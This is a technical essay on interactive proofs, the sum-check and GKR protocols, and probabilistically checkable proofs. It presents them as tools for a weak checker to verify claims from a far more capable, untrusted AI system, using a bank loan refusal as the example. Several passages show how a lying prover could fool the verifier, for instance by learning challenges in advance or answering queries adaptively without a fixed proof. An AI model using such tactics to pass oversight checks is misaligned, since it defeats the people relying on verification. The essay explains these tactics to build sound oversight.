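# Verifying AI decisions when the system making the claim is far more capable than its checker

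## How can a weak checker catch a liar more powerful than itself?

An AI system that makes or recommends a decision also claims, at least implicitly, that the decision is right. Somebody has to accept or reject that claim, which is hard when the person or program checking it could not have done the work. Cryptographers and complexity theorists (who study how much time and memory problems require) have worked on an abstract version of this problem since the 1980s. They ask how a party with little computing power can test the claims of a much more powerful one without trusting it or redoing its work. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), now describes the oversight of advanced AI in much the same terms, with a trusted checker that has limited computing power and a stronger system that the checker does not trust.

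Take one decision. A bank's AI system refuses a loan, and the bank makes four claims about the refusal:

1. The model that the regulator approved produced this applicant's score.
2. The model's error rate is below 2%.
3. No applicant's result depends on a barred attribute, such as religion.
4. The refusal was fair.

These claims differ in kind, though a compliance report could list them as if they were alike. The claim about the score concerns one finished computation, which anyone with the model, the application and enough hardware could rerun. The claim about the error rate also concerns a computation if it refers to a fixed file of past loans, but it is a forecast if it refers to next year's applicants. The claim about the barred attribute covers everyone who could ever fill in the form. "Fair" has no exact meaning that all the parties accept. How much a weak checker can help the applicant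 depends on which of these claims someone can turn into a provable statement.

### Prover and verifier

The prover makes a claim and tries to convince the verifier, the weaker party that accepts or rejects it. In the loan case, the prover is the bank's AI system and the verifier might be a program on an auditor's laptop. The verifier has to catch a false claim whether the prover is lying or has made an honest mistake.

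Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), in *Delegating Computation*, give the standard definition of an interactive proof. The two parties exchange messages, the verifier tosses coins to help choose its questions, and at the end it accepts or rejects. The protocol needs two properties:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, a prover that follows the protocol gets the verifier to accept with probability at least *c*.
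- Soundness: if the claim is false, then whatever strategy the prover adopts, the verifier accepts with probability at most *s*.

By convention, *c* is 2/3 and *s* is 1/3 unless stated otherwise. Repetition can reduce the one-in-three chance of accepting a false claim. If the verifier always accepts honest proofs, as it does in the protocols below, it can run the exchange twenty times with fresh randomness and reject if any run fails. A false claim then survives with probability at most about 1 in 3.5 billion.

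Two details of the soundness condition protect the verifier from a more capable prover. First, the probability is over the verifier's own coin tosses, so the guarantee covers every false claim separately. A human reviewer who is right 95% of the time on average offers no such guarantee, because a prover that can choose its claims will look for the other 5%. Second, the condition covers every prover strategy, including those that would take more computing power than exists, so the verifier needs no estimate of how capable the AI system is. Soundness against every strategy is usually called statistical soundness, the term used in *Verifying Computations with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (Cormode, Thaler and Yi, 2011).

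A prover can be more capable than its verifier in several ways. It may have more computing power, so that it can carry out a trillion steps while the verifier can carry out only a million. It may have more knowledge. Goldwasser and colleagues mention provers that know the prime factors of a large number and can therefore settle questions about it that nobody else can, and a bank that has seen an applicant's full payment history is in a similar position. Or it may be better at arguing, and able to make a wrong answer sound right. Skill at argument doesn't help a prover in the protocols in this section, because the verifier runs a fixed list of arithmetical checks, but it can still mislead a loan officer who is reading a written justification.

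*State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022), a review of verified computation, separates two easily confused questions: whether the prover really ran the stated computation, and whether that computation does what its designers wanted. A proof that settles the first question leaves the second open. For example, the bank can prove beyond reasonable doubt that the approved model gave this applicant a low score, even if the model is a bad one.

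### Showing a solution, and showing that there is none

Some claims are easy to check because the prover can send evidence that the checker can test directly. Suppose the prover claims that some choice of true and false for the variables makes the formula (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃) true. It can send such a choice, called a satisfying assignment: x₁ true, x₂ false, x₃ true. The checker then substitutes these values and evaluates the formula. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ assignments, and finding one that works may take a very long search, but checking the one the prover sends still takes a single pass over the formula.

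Three standard classes describe how hard problems are to solve or check. A problem is in P, or polynomial time, if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Theorists use P as a rough stand-in for "feasible". A problem is in NP if every yes-answer has a written certificate that a polynomial-time checker can verify. A problem is in PSPACE if an algorithm can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

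Suppose the prover instead claims that *no* assignment satisfies the formula. It could list all 10³⁰ assignments and the clause that each one breaks, but the list would be too long for the verifier to read. Some formulas, such as one that requires both x₁ and not x₁, have short refutations. But nobody knows a kind of short certificate that works for every unsatisfiable formula, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists.

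A critic can refute the bank's claim that religion, the barred attribute, doesn't affect its decisions by finding two applicants who differ only in religion and get different results. No single pair can prove the claim, because it covers every possible applicant. If the application form has 40 yes-or-no entries, there are about a trillion of them.

Interactive proofs get past this obstacle, but only if the verifier asks random questions that the prover cannot predict. Kalai (2018), in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies*, explains why interaction without randomness would not help. If the verifier's questions followed a fixed rule, the prover could work them all out beforehand and write down the whole dialogue as an ordinary certificate, so the verifier could check only claims in NP.

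### The sum-check protocol

The main tool is a protocol that Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) traces work from complexity theory through this protocol to today's short cryptographic proofs, and most of what follows rests on it. The protocol checks one kind of claim, in which the prover states the sum of a polynomial g in several variables over every way of setting those variables to 0 or 1. The verifier has enough computing power to evaluate g at one point, but not at all of those settings.

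A small case shows the whole mechanism. Let

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁x₂ + 2x₂x₃ + x₁

and do all arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. Because 101 is prime, polynomials behave as they do in school algebra. In particular, two different straight lines meet in at most one point. There are eight settings of the variables, and the true total is 10.

The prover claims that the total is 10. In the first round it replaces x₁ with X and adds up g over the four settings of x₂ and x₃. The term x₁x₂ contributes X twice, the term 2x₂x₃ contributes 2 once, and the term x₁ contributes X four times, so the prover sends 6X + 2. The verifier checks that the values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to the claimed total, and they do, since 2 + 8 = 10. It then draws a random number between 0 and 100, say 5, and computes 6·5 + 2 = 32. The original claim is now replaced by a smaller one, that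 g(5, x₂, x₃) adds up to 32 over the four settings of x₂ and x₃.

The second round repeats this with x₂ open. The prover sends 12X + 10, the verifier checks that 10 + 22 = 32, draws 7, and gets 94. In the third round the prover sends 14X + 40, the verifier checks that 40 + 54 = 94, draws 3, and gets 82. No variables are left, so the claim is now that g(5, 7, 3) equals 82. The verifier computes this value by itself, gets 35 + 42 + 5 = 82, and accepts.

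Suppose instead that the prover claims 11. It cannot send 6X + 2, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 10 and the verifier would reject at once. It has to send some other line. Say it sends 7X + 2, for which 2 + 9 = 11. This passes the check, but at the challenge 5 it gives 37, where the honest line gives 32. The prover now has to defend a false claim about the smaller sum, so it must send another wrong line, and then another. Here are the two provers side by side, facing the same challenges:

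| Challenge | Honest prover: claim, line sent, new claim | Lying prover: claim, line sent, new claim |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10; 6X + 2; 32 | 11; 7X + 2; 37 |
| 7 | 32; 12X + 10; 94 | 37; 17X + 10; 28 |
| 3 | 94; 14X + 40; 82 | 28; 49X + 40; 86 |

The lying prover ends by claiming that g(5, 7, 3) is 86. The verifier computes 82 and rejects.

The lying prover could have escaped only by luck. Each false line meets the true one in at most one point out of 101. If the verifier's random challenge hits that point, the false claim turns into a true one and the prover can be honest from then on. (All three false lines in the table meet the true lines at X = 0, so a challenge of 0 in any round would have saved this prover.) The chance is at most 1/101 in each of the three rounds, so a prover claiming 11 escapes with probability at most 3/101, or about 3%. A more intelligent prover can't beat that bound,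 because it has to choose where its false line meets the true one before it sees the challenge.

The prover must send its line before it learns the challenge. If it knew in advance that the first challenge would be 5, it could send 62X + 25. The values at 0 and 1 add up to 112, which is 11 modulo 101, and the value at 5 is 32, the same as on the honest line. The prover could then answer every later round honestly, and no later check would reveal the lie.

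The verifier must also require the prover to send a straight line. With no limit on the degree, the prover could send a polynomial that matches 6X + 2 at every value except X = 1, where it is too big by one. The total would be 11, and the verifier would miss the lie unless its challenge was 1. Changing a low-degree polynomial at one value, while keeping its degree low, changes it at almost every other value too, so a random challenge is likely to expose the lie.

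The check would also be too weak if the verifier drew its challenges only from 0 and 1. A prover could then lie about one of the two values and tell the truth about the other, and the verifier would catch it only by picking the false value in all three rounds, which has a one in eight chance.

In general, g has m variables and degree at most d in each, and the arithmetic runs over a finite field with |F| elements (a number system like the integers modulo a prime). Goldwasser and colleagues show that the verifier then accepts a false claim with probability at most md/|F|. The field of 101 elements was for convenience. With 50 variables, degree 1 and a field of about 2⁶¹ elements, the bound is about 2 in 10¹⁷. The verifier goes through 50 short rounds and evaluates g once, while computing the sum directly would take about 10¹⁵ evaluations.

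### From formulas to polynomials

To apply this to logic, the parties rewrite the formula as arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). On inputs of 0 and 1 the resulting polynomial gives 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Adding it up over all 0/1 inputs therefore *counts* the satisfying assignments, and the claim that there are none becomes the claim that the sum is 0. The prover and verifier run sum-check on it. (They need a field with more than 2ᵐ elements, since modulo 101 a formula with exactly 101 satisfying assignments would also add up to 0.)

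A polynomial-time verifier can check that none of 10³⁰ candidates is a solution, even though nobody knows how to write a short proof of that fact.

The method works only if the checker can evaluate the polynomial at points like (5, 7, 3), which don't correspond to any combination of true and false. The checker can do this because it has the formula. A human judge can't give an answer at such a point, so the method fails when correctness depends on human judgment.

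Adi Shamir extended the idea to PSPACE, also in 1992. PSPACE includes claims with alternating quantifiers, which have the form "there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ such that..." The claim that White can force a win within n moves has this form, since White needs some move that works against every reply. In arithmetic, "for every x" becomes the product of the values at 0 and 1, and "there is an x" becomes the arithmetical version of "or" applied to the same two values. The degree can double with each quantifier, which would soon make the polynomials too long to send. Textbook versions of the proof therefore add steps that lower the degree by replacing x² with x, which changes nothing when x is 0 or 1. With these steps, the protocol covers every problem in PSPACE. Conversely, a machine with polynomial memory can work out the prover's best strategy by trying every course the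 conversation could take, reusing the same memory each time, so nothing outside PSPACE has an interactive proof. This gives IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs.

### Why the honest prover is too expensive

IP = PSPACE implies that a checker with modest resources can, with high probability, catch false claims from a prover of any power on every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Theorists believe this class is much larger than NP. The difficulty for AI oversight is completeness, because the checker is guaranteed to accept a true claim only if some prover can carry out the honest prover's part of the protocol.

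In the sum-check example, the prover added up g over four settings, then two, then one. With 100 variables, the first message alone requires a sum over 2⁹⁹ settings, unless g has some structure that permits a shortcut. Thaler (2017), in *The GKR Protocol and Its Efficient Implementation*, states that no real-world entity can play the prover in these protocols, because none can solve large PSPACE-complete problems (the hardest in PSPACE) in the worst case. This limit also applies to a very capable AI system, because it is still a physical machine.

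Scaling the protocol down to computations that somebody can actually perform also fails, because the honest prover still has too much work to do. By Thaler's account, if a computation takes T steps and s cells of memory, the honest prover in the scaled-down protocol needs about 2 to the power s·log T steps. (Kalai gives the exponent as s², which is the same when T is as large as 2ˢ.) For example, an easy problem on an input of a million bits might need only about 20 bits of working memory and a million steps. The exponent is then roughly 400, and 2⁴⁰⁰ is more than 10¹²⁰, so the bank would never finish proving a score that it could compute in a fraction of a second.

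Kalai sets out what a usable scheme would need. Checking must take far less time than computing, and proving must not take much more, at most some polynomial in the computation's running time T. False claims must also fail, a property called soundness. Theorists call a proof system with these properties doubly efficient. The limit on proving time applies only to the honest prover, and soundness should hold even against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power.

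### Checking a computation layer by layer

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum first published such a system in 2008. Researchers usually call it GKR after its three inventors. Their paper is subtitled *Interactive Proofs for Muggles*, after the people without magic in Harry Potter, because earlier work had called the all-powerful prover Merlin.

A computation can be represented as a circuit of S gates arranged in d layers, with the output at the top and the input at the bottom. Each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. The prover claims a certain output. MIT's *GKR Protocol* (2026), a set of course notes, begins with a naive way to check this claim. The verifier asks for the two values that feed the output gate and checks that they combine to give the claimed output. If the output is false and the check passes, at least one of the two values must be false. The verifier picks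 one of them at random and checks it the same way, continuing down to the input, which the verifier knows.

The procedure is quick but almost worthless. To catch a lie, the verifier may have to guess the false value correctly in every layer. With d layers, the chance of that is only 2⁻ᵈ, or about one in a million for 20 layers. Sum-check would have the same flaw if its challenges came only from 0 and 1, because the liar could hide the error in a single place and the verifier would probably look elsewhere.

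GKR repairs it in the same way, by extending each layer's values to a polynomial. The course notes have a toy circuit with arithmetic modulo 17. One layer has four gates, labelled (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), with values 1, 0, 0 and 0. The polynomial (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂) takes these values at the four labels, and it also has a value at each of the other 285 pairs of numbers modulo 17. Complexity theorists call this polynomial the low-degree extension of the layer. If the prover lies about one gate and claims the values 1, 1, 0 and 0, the matching polynomial is 1 − u₁. The lie changes only one of the four values, but the two polynomials differ at 256 of the 289 points. At (7, 11), for example, the true polynomial equals 9 and the false one equals 11. Checking a single random point therefore tests the whole layer, and it misses a lie far less often in a field of realistic size than in this toy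 example.

The verifier cannot compute these polynomials itself, since that would mean running the circuit. It gets the prover to vouch for them, one layer after another. Write Wᵢ for the polynomial of layer i, counting from the output down. The values in one layer determine those in the layer above it, and Thaler writes the relation as a sum:

Wᵢ(z) = Σ over b, c of [ addᵢ(z, b, c) · (Wᵢ₊₁(b) + Wᵢ₊₁(c)) + multᵢ(z, b, c) · Wᵢ₊₁(b) · Wᵢ₊₁(c) ]

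Here b and c run over the labels of the gates in the layer below. The function addᵢ equals 1 when gate z adds the outputs of gates b and c, and 0 otherwise; multᵢ does the same for multiplication. Both also extend to polynomials. The right-hand side is then the sum of a low-degree polynomial over 0/1 inputs, so sum-check can handle it.

Each step of the protocol starts with the prover's claimed value for Wᵢ at some point. The two parties run sum-check on the formula above, after which the verifier needs the values of Wᵢ₊₁ at two random points. It asks the prover for both. Checking them separately would double the number of open claims with every layer, so the verifier merges them first. The prover sends the polynomial that Wᵢ₊₁ follows along the line through the two points. The verifier checks that this polynomial agrees with the two values, then picks a random point on the line. This leaves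 one claim, about the value of Wᵢ₊₁ at that point. After d such steps the claim concerns the input, and the verifier computes that last value itself.

Cormode and colleagues add that the checker can do this as the input streams past, without storing it. An auditor could read through a bank's loan file once, keep a few numbers, and use them to check later claims about the whole file.

The running times are very different from those of the older protocol. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the honest prover can run in time polynomial in S. The verifier's time is the input length multiplied by a polynomial in d and log S, so it depends on the number of gates only through the logarithm. Thaler describes how later work made the protocol practical. A straightforward prover needs on the order of S³ steps, but an improvement he developed with Cormode and Mitzenmacher reduces this to about S log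 S. For a circuit with a million gates, this cuts the prover's work from 10¹⁸ steps to about 20 million.

The messages are also short. For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates and 20 layers, the whole proof is a few hundred field elements, or a few kilobytes, according to the MIT notes. That looks somewhat low because it leaves out constant factors. Thaler counts three field elements per round and two rounds per layer for each bit in a gate's label, which gives closer to two thousand elements, still few enough to fit in an email.

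The verifier has to evaluate the wiring functions addᵢ and multᵢ at random points without time to read the whole circuit, so the circuit needs a short description from which the verifier can work out how any given gate connects. Circuits with repeated structure usually have one, and Thaler lists matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, as an example. For an irregular circuit, the verifier can do the slow work on the wiring before it sees any input, but Goldwasser and colleagues warn that it can safely use the results for only one proof. Reusing them destroys soundness, even if the input is different.

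For the loan, this makes the claim about the score provable in principle, however capable the bank's system is. But the verifier's time depends on the length of the input, and if the model's weights count as input, the verifier has to read all of them. For a single run of a simple network, that takes about as long as running the model. The verifier saves time when one proof covers many applicants, or when it can get a trustworthy value of the weights' polynomial at the random point from another source. Goldwasser and colleagues show that in the second case the verifier's time depends on the input's length only through logarithms. The error rate on a fixed file of past loans is easier to verify than a single score, because one proof covers the whole file.

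The claim about the barred attribute is harder to prove, but it may still be possible. The bank could build one circuit that runs the model on all trillion possible applicants, twice each, and compares the results. Running the copies side by side adds only about 40 layers, so the auditor's work barely grows. The bank's work grows by a factor of two trillion, and whether it can do that much computation depends on the model. If the form had 300 entries instead of 40, no prover could run every case, and the bank would need to understand the model well enough to prove the claim without running them all.

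The verifier's work in GKR also grows with the depth of the circuit, and better engineering can't remove this limit. The protocol therefore helps with computations that split into many parallel parts. When each step has to wait for the one before it, the depth is close to the running time and the verifier saves little or no work. Kalai describes it as an open problem whether every computation with T steps and S cells of memory has an interactive proof in which the verifier's time is proportional to S and the prover's is polynomial in T. Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum came close in 2016, with a verifier whose time is proportional to S·Tᵉ for any constant e above zero.

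Even a full solution would not cover computations that need about as much memory as time. Everything with an interactive proof lies in PSPACE, so a verifier that works much faster than such a computation would give a way to do it with less memory than it needs. To cover these computations, the verifier can either read a long written proof in only a few places, which requires that the prover cannot alter the text afterwards, or accept soundness only against provers with limited computing power.

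## How can a proof be checked by reading only a few symbols of it?

Suppose the bank writes out all one million steps of the computation that produced the applicant's score, and the auditor has time to read 100. If one step is false, a random sample of 100 steps has a 0.01% chance of including it. The auditor would have to read half a million steps to have an even chance of finding it. A cheating prover needs only one false step, because every later step can follow correctly from it and still lead to the wrong score.

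In a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), the prover encodes the steps of the proof with so much redundancy that it can't confine an error to one place. If the claim is false, a large share of the verifier's possible spot checks will fail whatever string the prover writes, so the verifier needs to make only a few.

### The PCP theorem

The verifier receives a claim of length n and can look up any position in a long string, the proof. It tosses r(n) coins, uses the results to choose q(n) positions, reads the bits there, and accepts or rejects. A problem belongs to the class PCP(r, q) if some polynomial-time verifier of this kind meets two conditions:

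- If the claim is true, there is a string that it accepts with probability 1.
- If the claim is false, it rejects every string with probability at least 1/2.

These are completeness and soundness again, with a written string in place of the prover's strategy.

The PCP theorem states that NP = PCP(O(log n), O(1)). This means that every claim with an ordinary, checkable certificate also has a proof that a verifier can test by tossing a number of coins proportional to log n and reading a number of bits that doesn't depend on n. Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra, and then Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy, proved it in two 1992 papers. *CSE 533*, a set of course notes on the theorem, suggests thinking of the number of bits read as 100.

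The limit on coin tosses keeps the proof short. With r tosses there are 2ʳ outcomes, and each outcome leads the checker to q positions, so it can read at most q·2ʳ different positions across all outcomes. If r is a constant multiple of log n, that number is polynomial in n. A checker could then go through every outcome in polynomial time, so these proofs cover only problems in NP.

NP is a broad class, though, and includes claims of the form "this statement has a formal proof of at most a million lines". If the bank understood its model well enough to find a formal proof that religion never affects a decision, it could rewrite that proof as a PCP, even for an application form with 300 entries.

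Repetition reduces the error here too. A false claim passes all 20 runs with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576. At 100 positions per run, the verifier reads 2,000 bits in total, and it would read no more if the proof were a thousand times longer.

### One construction from start to finish

The full PCP theorem has a long proof, but the proof of a weaker version fits in a few pages and contains most of the ideas. Katz (2008), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, describes a PCP in which the verifier reads 11 bits per run, though the proof it checks is exponentially long.

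The claim must be written as a system of quadratic equations modulo 2, where every variable is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Any claim in NP can be rewritten this way. For a computation, the prover can use one variable for the output of each gate and one equation for each gate. An "and" gate with inputs s and t and output u becomes u = st. Katz adds that we should not expect to simplify every NP claim further to linear equations, because linear algebra solves those quickly and P would then equal NP.

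*Lecture 15*, another set of course notes, has a system small enough to follow by hand:

- x₁ + x₂x₃ = 1
- x₁x₂ + x₂ + x₃ = 0
- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1

Its only solution is (1, 0, 0). If the right-hand side of the top equation changes from 1 to 0, the system has no solution, and a prover who claims it has one is lying. The three tests below catch that lie in different ways.

An honest prover starts from a solution a and computes all n² products aᵢaⱼ. For every possible selection of these products, it writes down their sum modulo 2. With three variables there are nine products and 2⁹ = 512 selections, so the proof is a table of 512 bits, and each selection is the address of one bit. For the solution (1, 0, 0), only the product a₁a₁ equals 1, so a bit is 1 exactly when its address includes that product.

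A table of this kind is linear, meaning that if you add two addresses (modulo 2, position by position), the entry at the resulting address is the sum of the two original entries. Two different linear tables differ at exactly half of their addresses, so a prover that changes one bit of its solution and encodes the result properly has to change half the table.

The prover might write a table that isn't linear, so the verifier runs a linearity test. It picks two random addresses v and w, reads the entries at v, w and v + w, and rejects unless the first two add up to the third. If the prover has corrupted 1% of a linear table, the three reads include exactly one bad entry almost 3% of the time, and the check always fails when exactly one entry is bad. Katz proves that any table that differs from every linear table in at least a fraction ε of its entries fails with probability at least ε.

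Any table that usually passes the linearity test must be close to a linear one. Katz's argument starts by computing many candidates for the entry at each address v. Each other address r gives one candidate, the entry at v + r plus the entry at r. If the test fails with probability τ, at least a fraction 1 − 2τ of the candidates for v agree with each other. If τ is below 1/6, the most common candidates form an exactly linear table, which differs from the prover's table in at most a fraction 3τ of its entries.

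**The consistency test.** A table can be linear without coming from a solution. In the altered system, the prover could write the linear table in which the "products" a₁a₁ and a₂a₃ are 1 and all the others are 0. A verifier that only plugs these numbers into the three equations will find that they all hold: 1 + 1 = 0, 0 = 0 and 1 = 1. But no assignment produces these numbers, since a₂a₃ = 1 requires a₂ and a₃ both to be 1, and the table gives 0 for each.

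To detect this, the verifier chooses two random sets of variables, X and Y. It looks up the sum of all products aᵢaⱼ with i in X and j in Y. Then it looks up the sum of the variables in each set and multiplies the two sums. In a consistent table, the two results always match. In the false table, they differ whenever X contains x₂ and Y contains x₃, which happens a quarter of the time. Katz shows that this check catches any inconsistent table at least a quarter of the time.

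**The random-combination test.** The prover could instead encode (1, 0, 0) properly, even though it breaks the top equation. Spot-checking a few equations would probably miss one broken equation in a million, so the verifier combines them. It tosses a coin for each equation and adds up those that came up heads, which gives a single new equation in the products aᵢaⱼ. The table holds every sum of these products, so the verifier can look up the value of the left-hand side. If only one equation is broken, the combined equation is wrong exactly when that equation's coin came up heads, so a single lookup catches the error half the time, however many equations there are. The chance is the same if several are broken.

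The prover can also cheat by exploiting the random-combination test, which needs entries at only eight of the 512 addresses, one for each subset of the three equations. It could write an honest-looking table for (1, 0, 0) and flip the four entries that would expose the cheating. The linearity test would rarely detect four flipped bits in 512. So instead of reading the entry at an address v directly, the verifier picks a random address r, reads the entries at r and r + v, and adds them. Each of these two addresses is random on its own, so the flipped bits help the prover in only 1 case out of 64. The consistency test also uses this technique, which is called self-correction.

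With self-correction, the linearity test takes three reads, the consistency test six and the random-combination test two. In Katz's analysis, if the table for a false claim differs from every linear table in at least 1/48 of its entries, the linearity test rejects it with probability at least 1/48. If the table is closer than that to a linear one, its numbers are either inconsistent or break an equation, and one of the other tests rejects it with probability at least 1/8. *Lecture 08*, course notes from 2025, divides false proofs into the same cases. In either case, each run rejects a false claim with probability at least 1/48, so 657 runs bring the chance of accepting it below one in a million. The checker reads about 7,200 bits in total, whether the system of equations has 20 variables or a million. Katz did not try to find the best constants.

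The price is the length of the table. With 20 variables it has 2⁴⁰⁰ entries, more than any physical prover could write.

The verifier also still has to read the equations, since it adds them up. Katz describes a variant, called a PCP of proximity, in which the verifier also checks a particular assignment without reading all of it. It looks up a few positions of the assignment and compares them with the encoded assignment. The guarantee is weaker. The verifier rejects with constant probability if the assignment is far from every solution, but an assignment with a few wrong bits can pass. An auditor who checked a huge loan file this way would get evidence that the file is close to one for which the claim holds, but could miss a few altered records.

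### Getting the length down

Low-degree polynomials, which the sum-check protocol also uses, give a much shorter code. Suppose a solution has a million bits. The prover arranges them on a six-dimensional grid with ten positions along each side and, as in GKR, forms their low-degree extension, which here is a polynomial in six variables with degree at most 9 in each. The prover's table of its values over a field of about a million elements has about 10³⁶ entries. That is still far too many to write, but it is only the sixth power of a million, while Katz's table for a million variables would have 2 to the power 10¹² entries. Two different such polynomials have total degree at most 54 and so agree on at most 0.0054% of the points, which means a false solution again changes nearly the whole table.

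The verifier must now test that the table comes from a low-degree polynomial. To allow this, the prover adds a second table, which lists, for every straight line through the space, the one-variable polynomial that the main table should follow along that line. The verifier picks a random line and a random point on it, and compares the two tables there. *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2026) gives the guarantee that, over a large enough field, if the test fails with a small probability δ, the main table differs from a low-degree polynomial in a fraction of at most 4δ of its entries.

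The test makes only two lookups, but an entry in the table of lines has 55 coefficients, or about 1,100 bits, and that number grows with the size of the problem. Arora and Safra dealt with this by composing proofs. The verifier checks a second, smaller PCP, which proves that the long entry would have passed, instead of reading the entry itself. After a few rounds, the strings left to check are so short that even the exponentially long construction is short enough to use.

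Composition also made the theorem hard to prove and to teach. Woodcock and colleagues cite a judgement that the original proof is among the most complicated in the theory of computation. Amireddy and colleagues avoid composition by rewriting each line's polynomial so that a verifier can test it in a few places. They do this by splitting exponents into digits. In base ten, X⁴⁷ becomes the product of a variable for "4 tens" and a variable for "7 units", so a polynomial of degree 54 in one variable turns into a polynomial of degree 2 in twenty variables. Their verifier and honest prover each take about a page of pseudocode. They report that their proof now also exists in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs line by line. This matters to anyone who plans to trust a PCP verifier, because the verifier's guarantee depends on the theorem being correct.

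### The theorem as a gap

Each outcome of the verifier's coin tosses leads to a test on a few bits of the proof. Together, these tests form a long system of constraints whose unknowns are the bits of the proof. If the original claim is true, some assignment meets every constraint, and if it is false, every assignment breaks at least half of them. The PCP theorem can therefore be restated as saying that an efficient procedure can turn any claim in NP into a system of small constraints that can all be met together if the claim is true, while every assignment breaks at least a constant fraction of them if it is false. Conversely, a verifier given such a system can pick a constraint at random and check whether the proof meets it.

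An ordinary system has no such gap. A million equations may have no solution even though some assignment satisfies all but one of them, which is why the auditor's 100 random steps were useless. If P and NP differ, no efficient algorithm can always tell whether a system with the gap allows every constraint to hold or only, say, 99% of them (the exact figure depends on the kind of constraint). Complexity theorists have used this to show that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately.

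Irit Dinur used the gap form in 2005 for a very different proof of the theorem. She starts from an ordinary system, in which a false claim may break only one constraint in a million, and widens the gap in rounds. Each round replaces the constraints with new ones that each check a cluster of old ones, found by taking short walks through the network that connects the variables. One broken constraint then shows up in many new ones. The network must be an expander, a graph so well connected that short walks spread out quickly. Otherwise, most walks might miss the broken part. Checking clusters makes each symbol larger, so a small inner PCP shrinks the symbols again at the end of the round. Each round multiplies the size of the system by a constant and roughly doubles the fraction of broken constraints, until that fraction reaches a fixed ceiling. For a million constraints, about 20 rounds are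 enough, and the total size stays polynomial.

Other work has focused on making these proofs shorter. Harsha and Sudan reworked the polynomial construction to produce a proof slightly longer than the cube of the original, with as few as 16 bits read. For a proof of a million symbols, the cube is 10¹⁸. *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX* (2024) gives a construction of quasi-linear length, meaning the original length times a power of its logarithm, and keeps the chance of accepting a false claim small without many repetitions. HDX stands for high-dimensional expanders, which are higher-dimensional versions of the networks in Dinur's proof. The construction's inner step still encodes an assignment together with all its products, as Katz's table does, but only for small pieces.

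### Two provers who cannot talk to each other

So far the proof has been a written string, but a verifier can get the same effect from two provers that can't communicate while it questions them. If it needs to look up 11 entries of a table, it sends all 11 addresses to one prover and one of them, chosen at random, to the other. The prover that receives one address can't see the verifier's other questions, so its answer can depend only on that address, which in effect commits it to a table. If the other prover departs from this table in any of its 11 answers, the verifier detects the mismatch with probability at least 1/11, and it can repeat the exchange.

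The table can be enormous because nobody has to write it out. A table with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries has addresses of only 1,000 bits, which fit easily into a question. In 1990 László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund used this to show that a polynomial-time verifier with two separated provers can check exactly the problems in NEXP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have certificates of up to exponential length. Theorists write this result as MIP = NEXP, where MIP stands for multi-prover interactive proofs. With one prover, the verifier can check only the problems in PSPACE, which theorists believe is a smaller class.

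The two provers may plan their lies together beforehand, so they could be two copies of the same AI model, but they must not be able to communicate once the questions start. Honest provers may need exponential time to answer questions about an exponentially long certificate, which is the same difficulty as in Shamir's protocol for PSPACE.

### Interactive oracle proofs

According to *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), most practical proof systems combine interactive proofs with probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs). They use an interactive oracle proof (IOP), in which the prover and verifier exchange messages, but the prover's messages are long and the verifier reads only a few bits of each. A PCP is an IOP in which the prover sends a single message. Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner introduced the general model in 2016, as did Reingold, Rothblum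 and Rothblum.

In the low-degree test, interaction saves the prover work. A PCP prover has to prepare for every question, so it writes down a polynomial for every line in the space. With a field of a million elements and six variables, that table has about 10⁷² entries. In an IOP, the prover first fixes the main table. The verifier then names one line, and the prover sends only the 55 coefficients for that line. Finally, the verifier picks a random point on the line and checks that the polynomial's value there matches the main table. The prover still has to choose the coefficients before it knows which point the verifier will test.

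### Fixed text and exact claims

All these guarantees assume that the prover fixes its text before it learns the questions. Suppose the auditor is checking the altered system, which has no solution, and emails the bank's AI the 11 addresses to ask for the bits. The AI can answer without a table. For the linearity test, it sends any two bits and their sum. For the consistency test, it sends zeros, since 0 = 0 × 0. For the random-combination test, it sends two bits that add up to whatever the equation requires. The auditor accepts unless an address happens to appear twice. Asking for one bit at a time is no safer because the prover could let its second answer depend on the first question, as Guan and colleagues point out. For this reason, Woodcock and colleagues describe the prover in a PCP as memoryless.

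An AI system that answers queries about a proof can remember earlier queries and adapt its later answers to them, so the verifier needs a way to keep the proof fixed. The verifier can store its own copy, if it has room for a text longer than the computation. It can question two provers that cannot communicate with each other. It can ask for a short cryptographic fingerprint of the whole proof before asking any questions. If it controls the machine that runs the prover, it can instead reset the prover to the same state before each question, so that the prover forgets the earlier ones.

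The claim must also be an exact statement about a computation, because Katz's verifier needs equations it can add together. A claim about the applicant's score or the error rate on a fixed file of past loans can be written as equations, but "the refusal was fair" cannot, nor can any step that asks a person for a judgement.

Even a perfect PCP doesn't show why a claim is true. Someone who reads an ordinary proof can follow the argument, learn from it and perhaps reuse it. The PCP verifier reads a few thousand bits, each the sum of a random-looking selection of products, and these establish only that the claim is almost certainly true. An applicant can't use them to work out what to change before she applies again. If the verifier rejects the string, the string isn't a valid proof, but the rejection doesn't identify which of the million steps is false. The score may even be correct, if the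 prover made its mistake while writing the proof.

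## What do universal arguments add, and what must the prover be unable to do?

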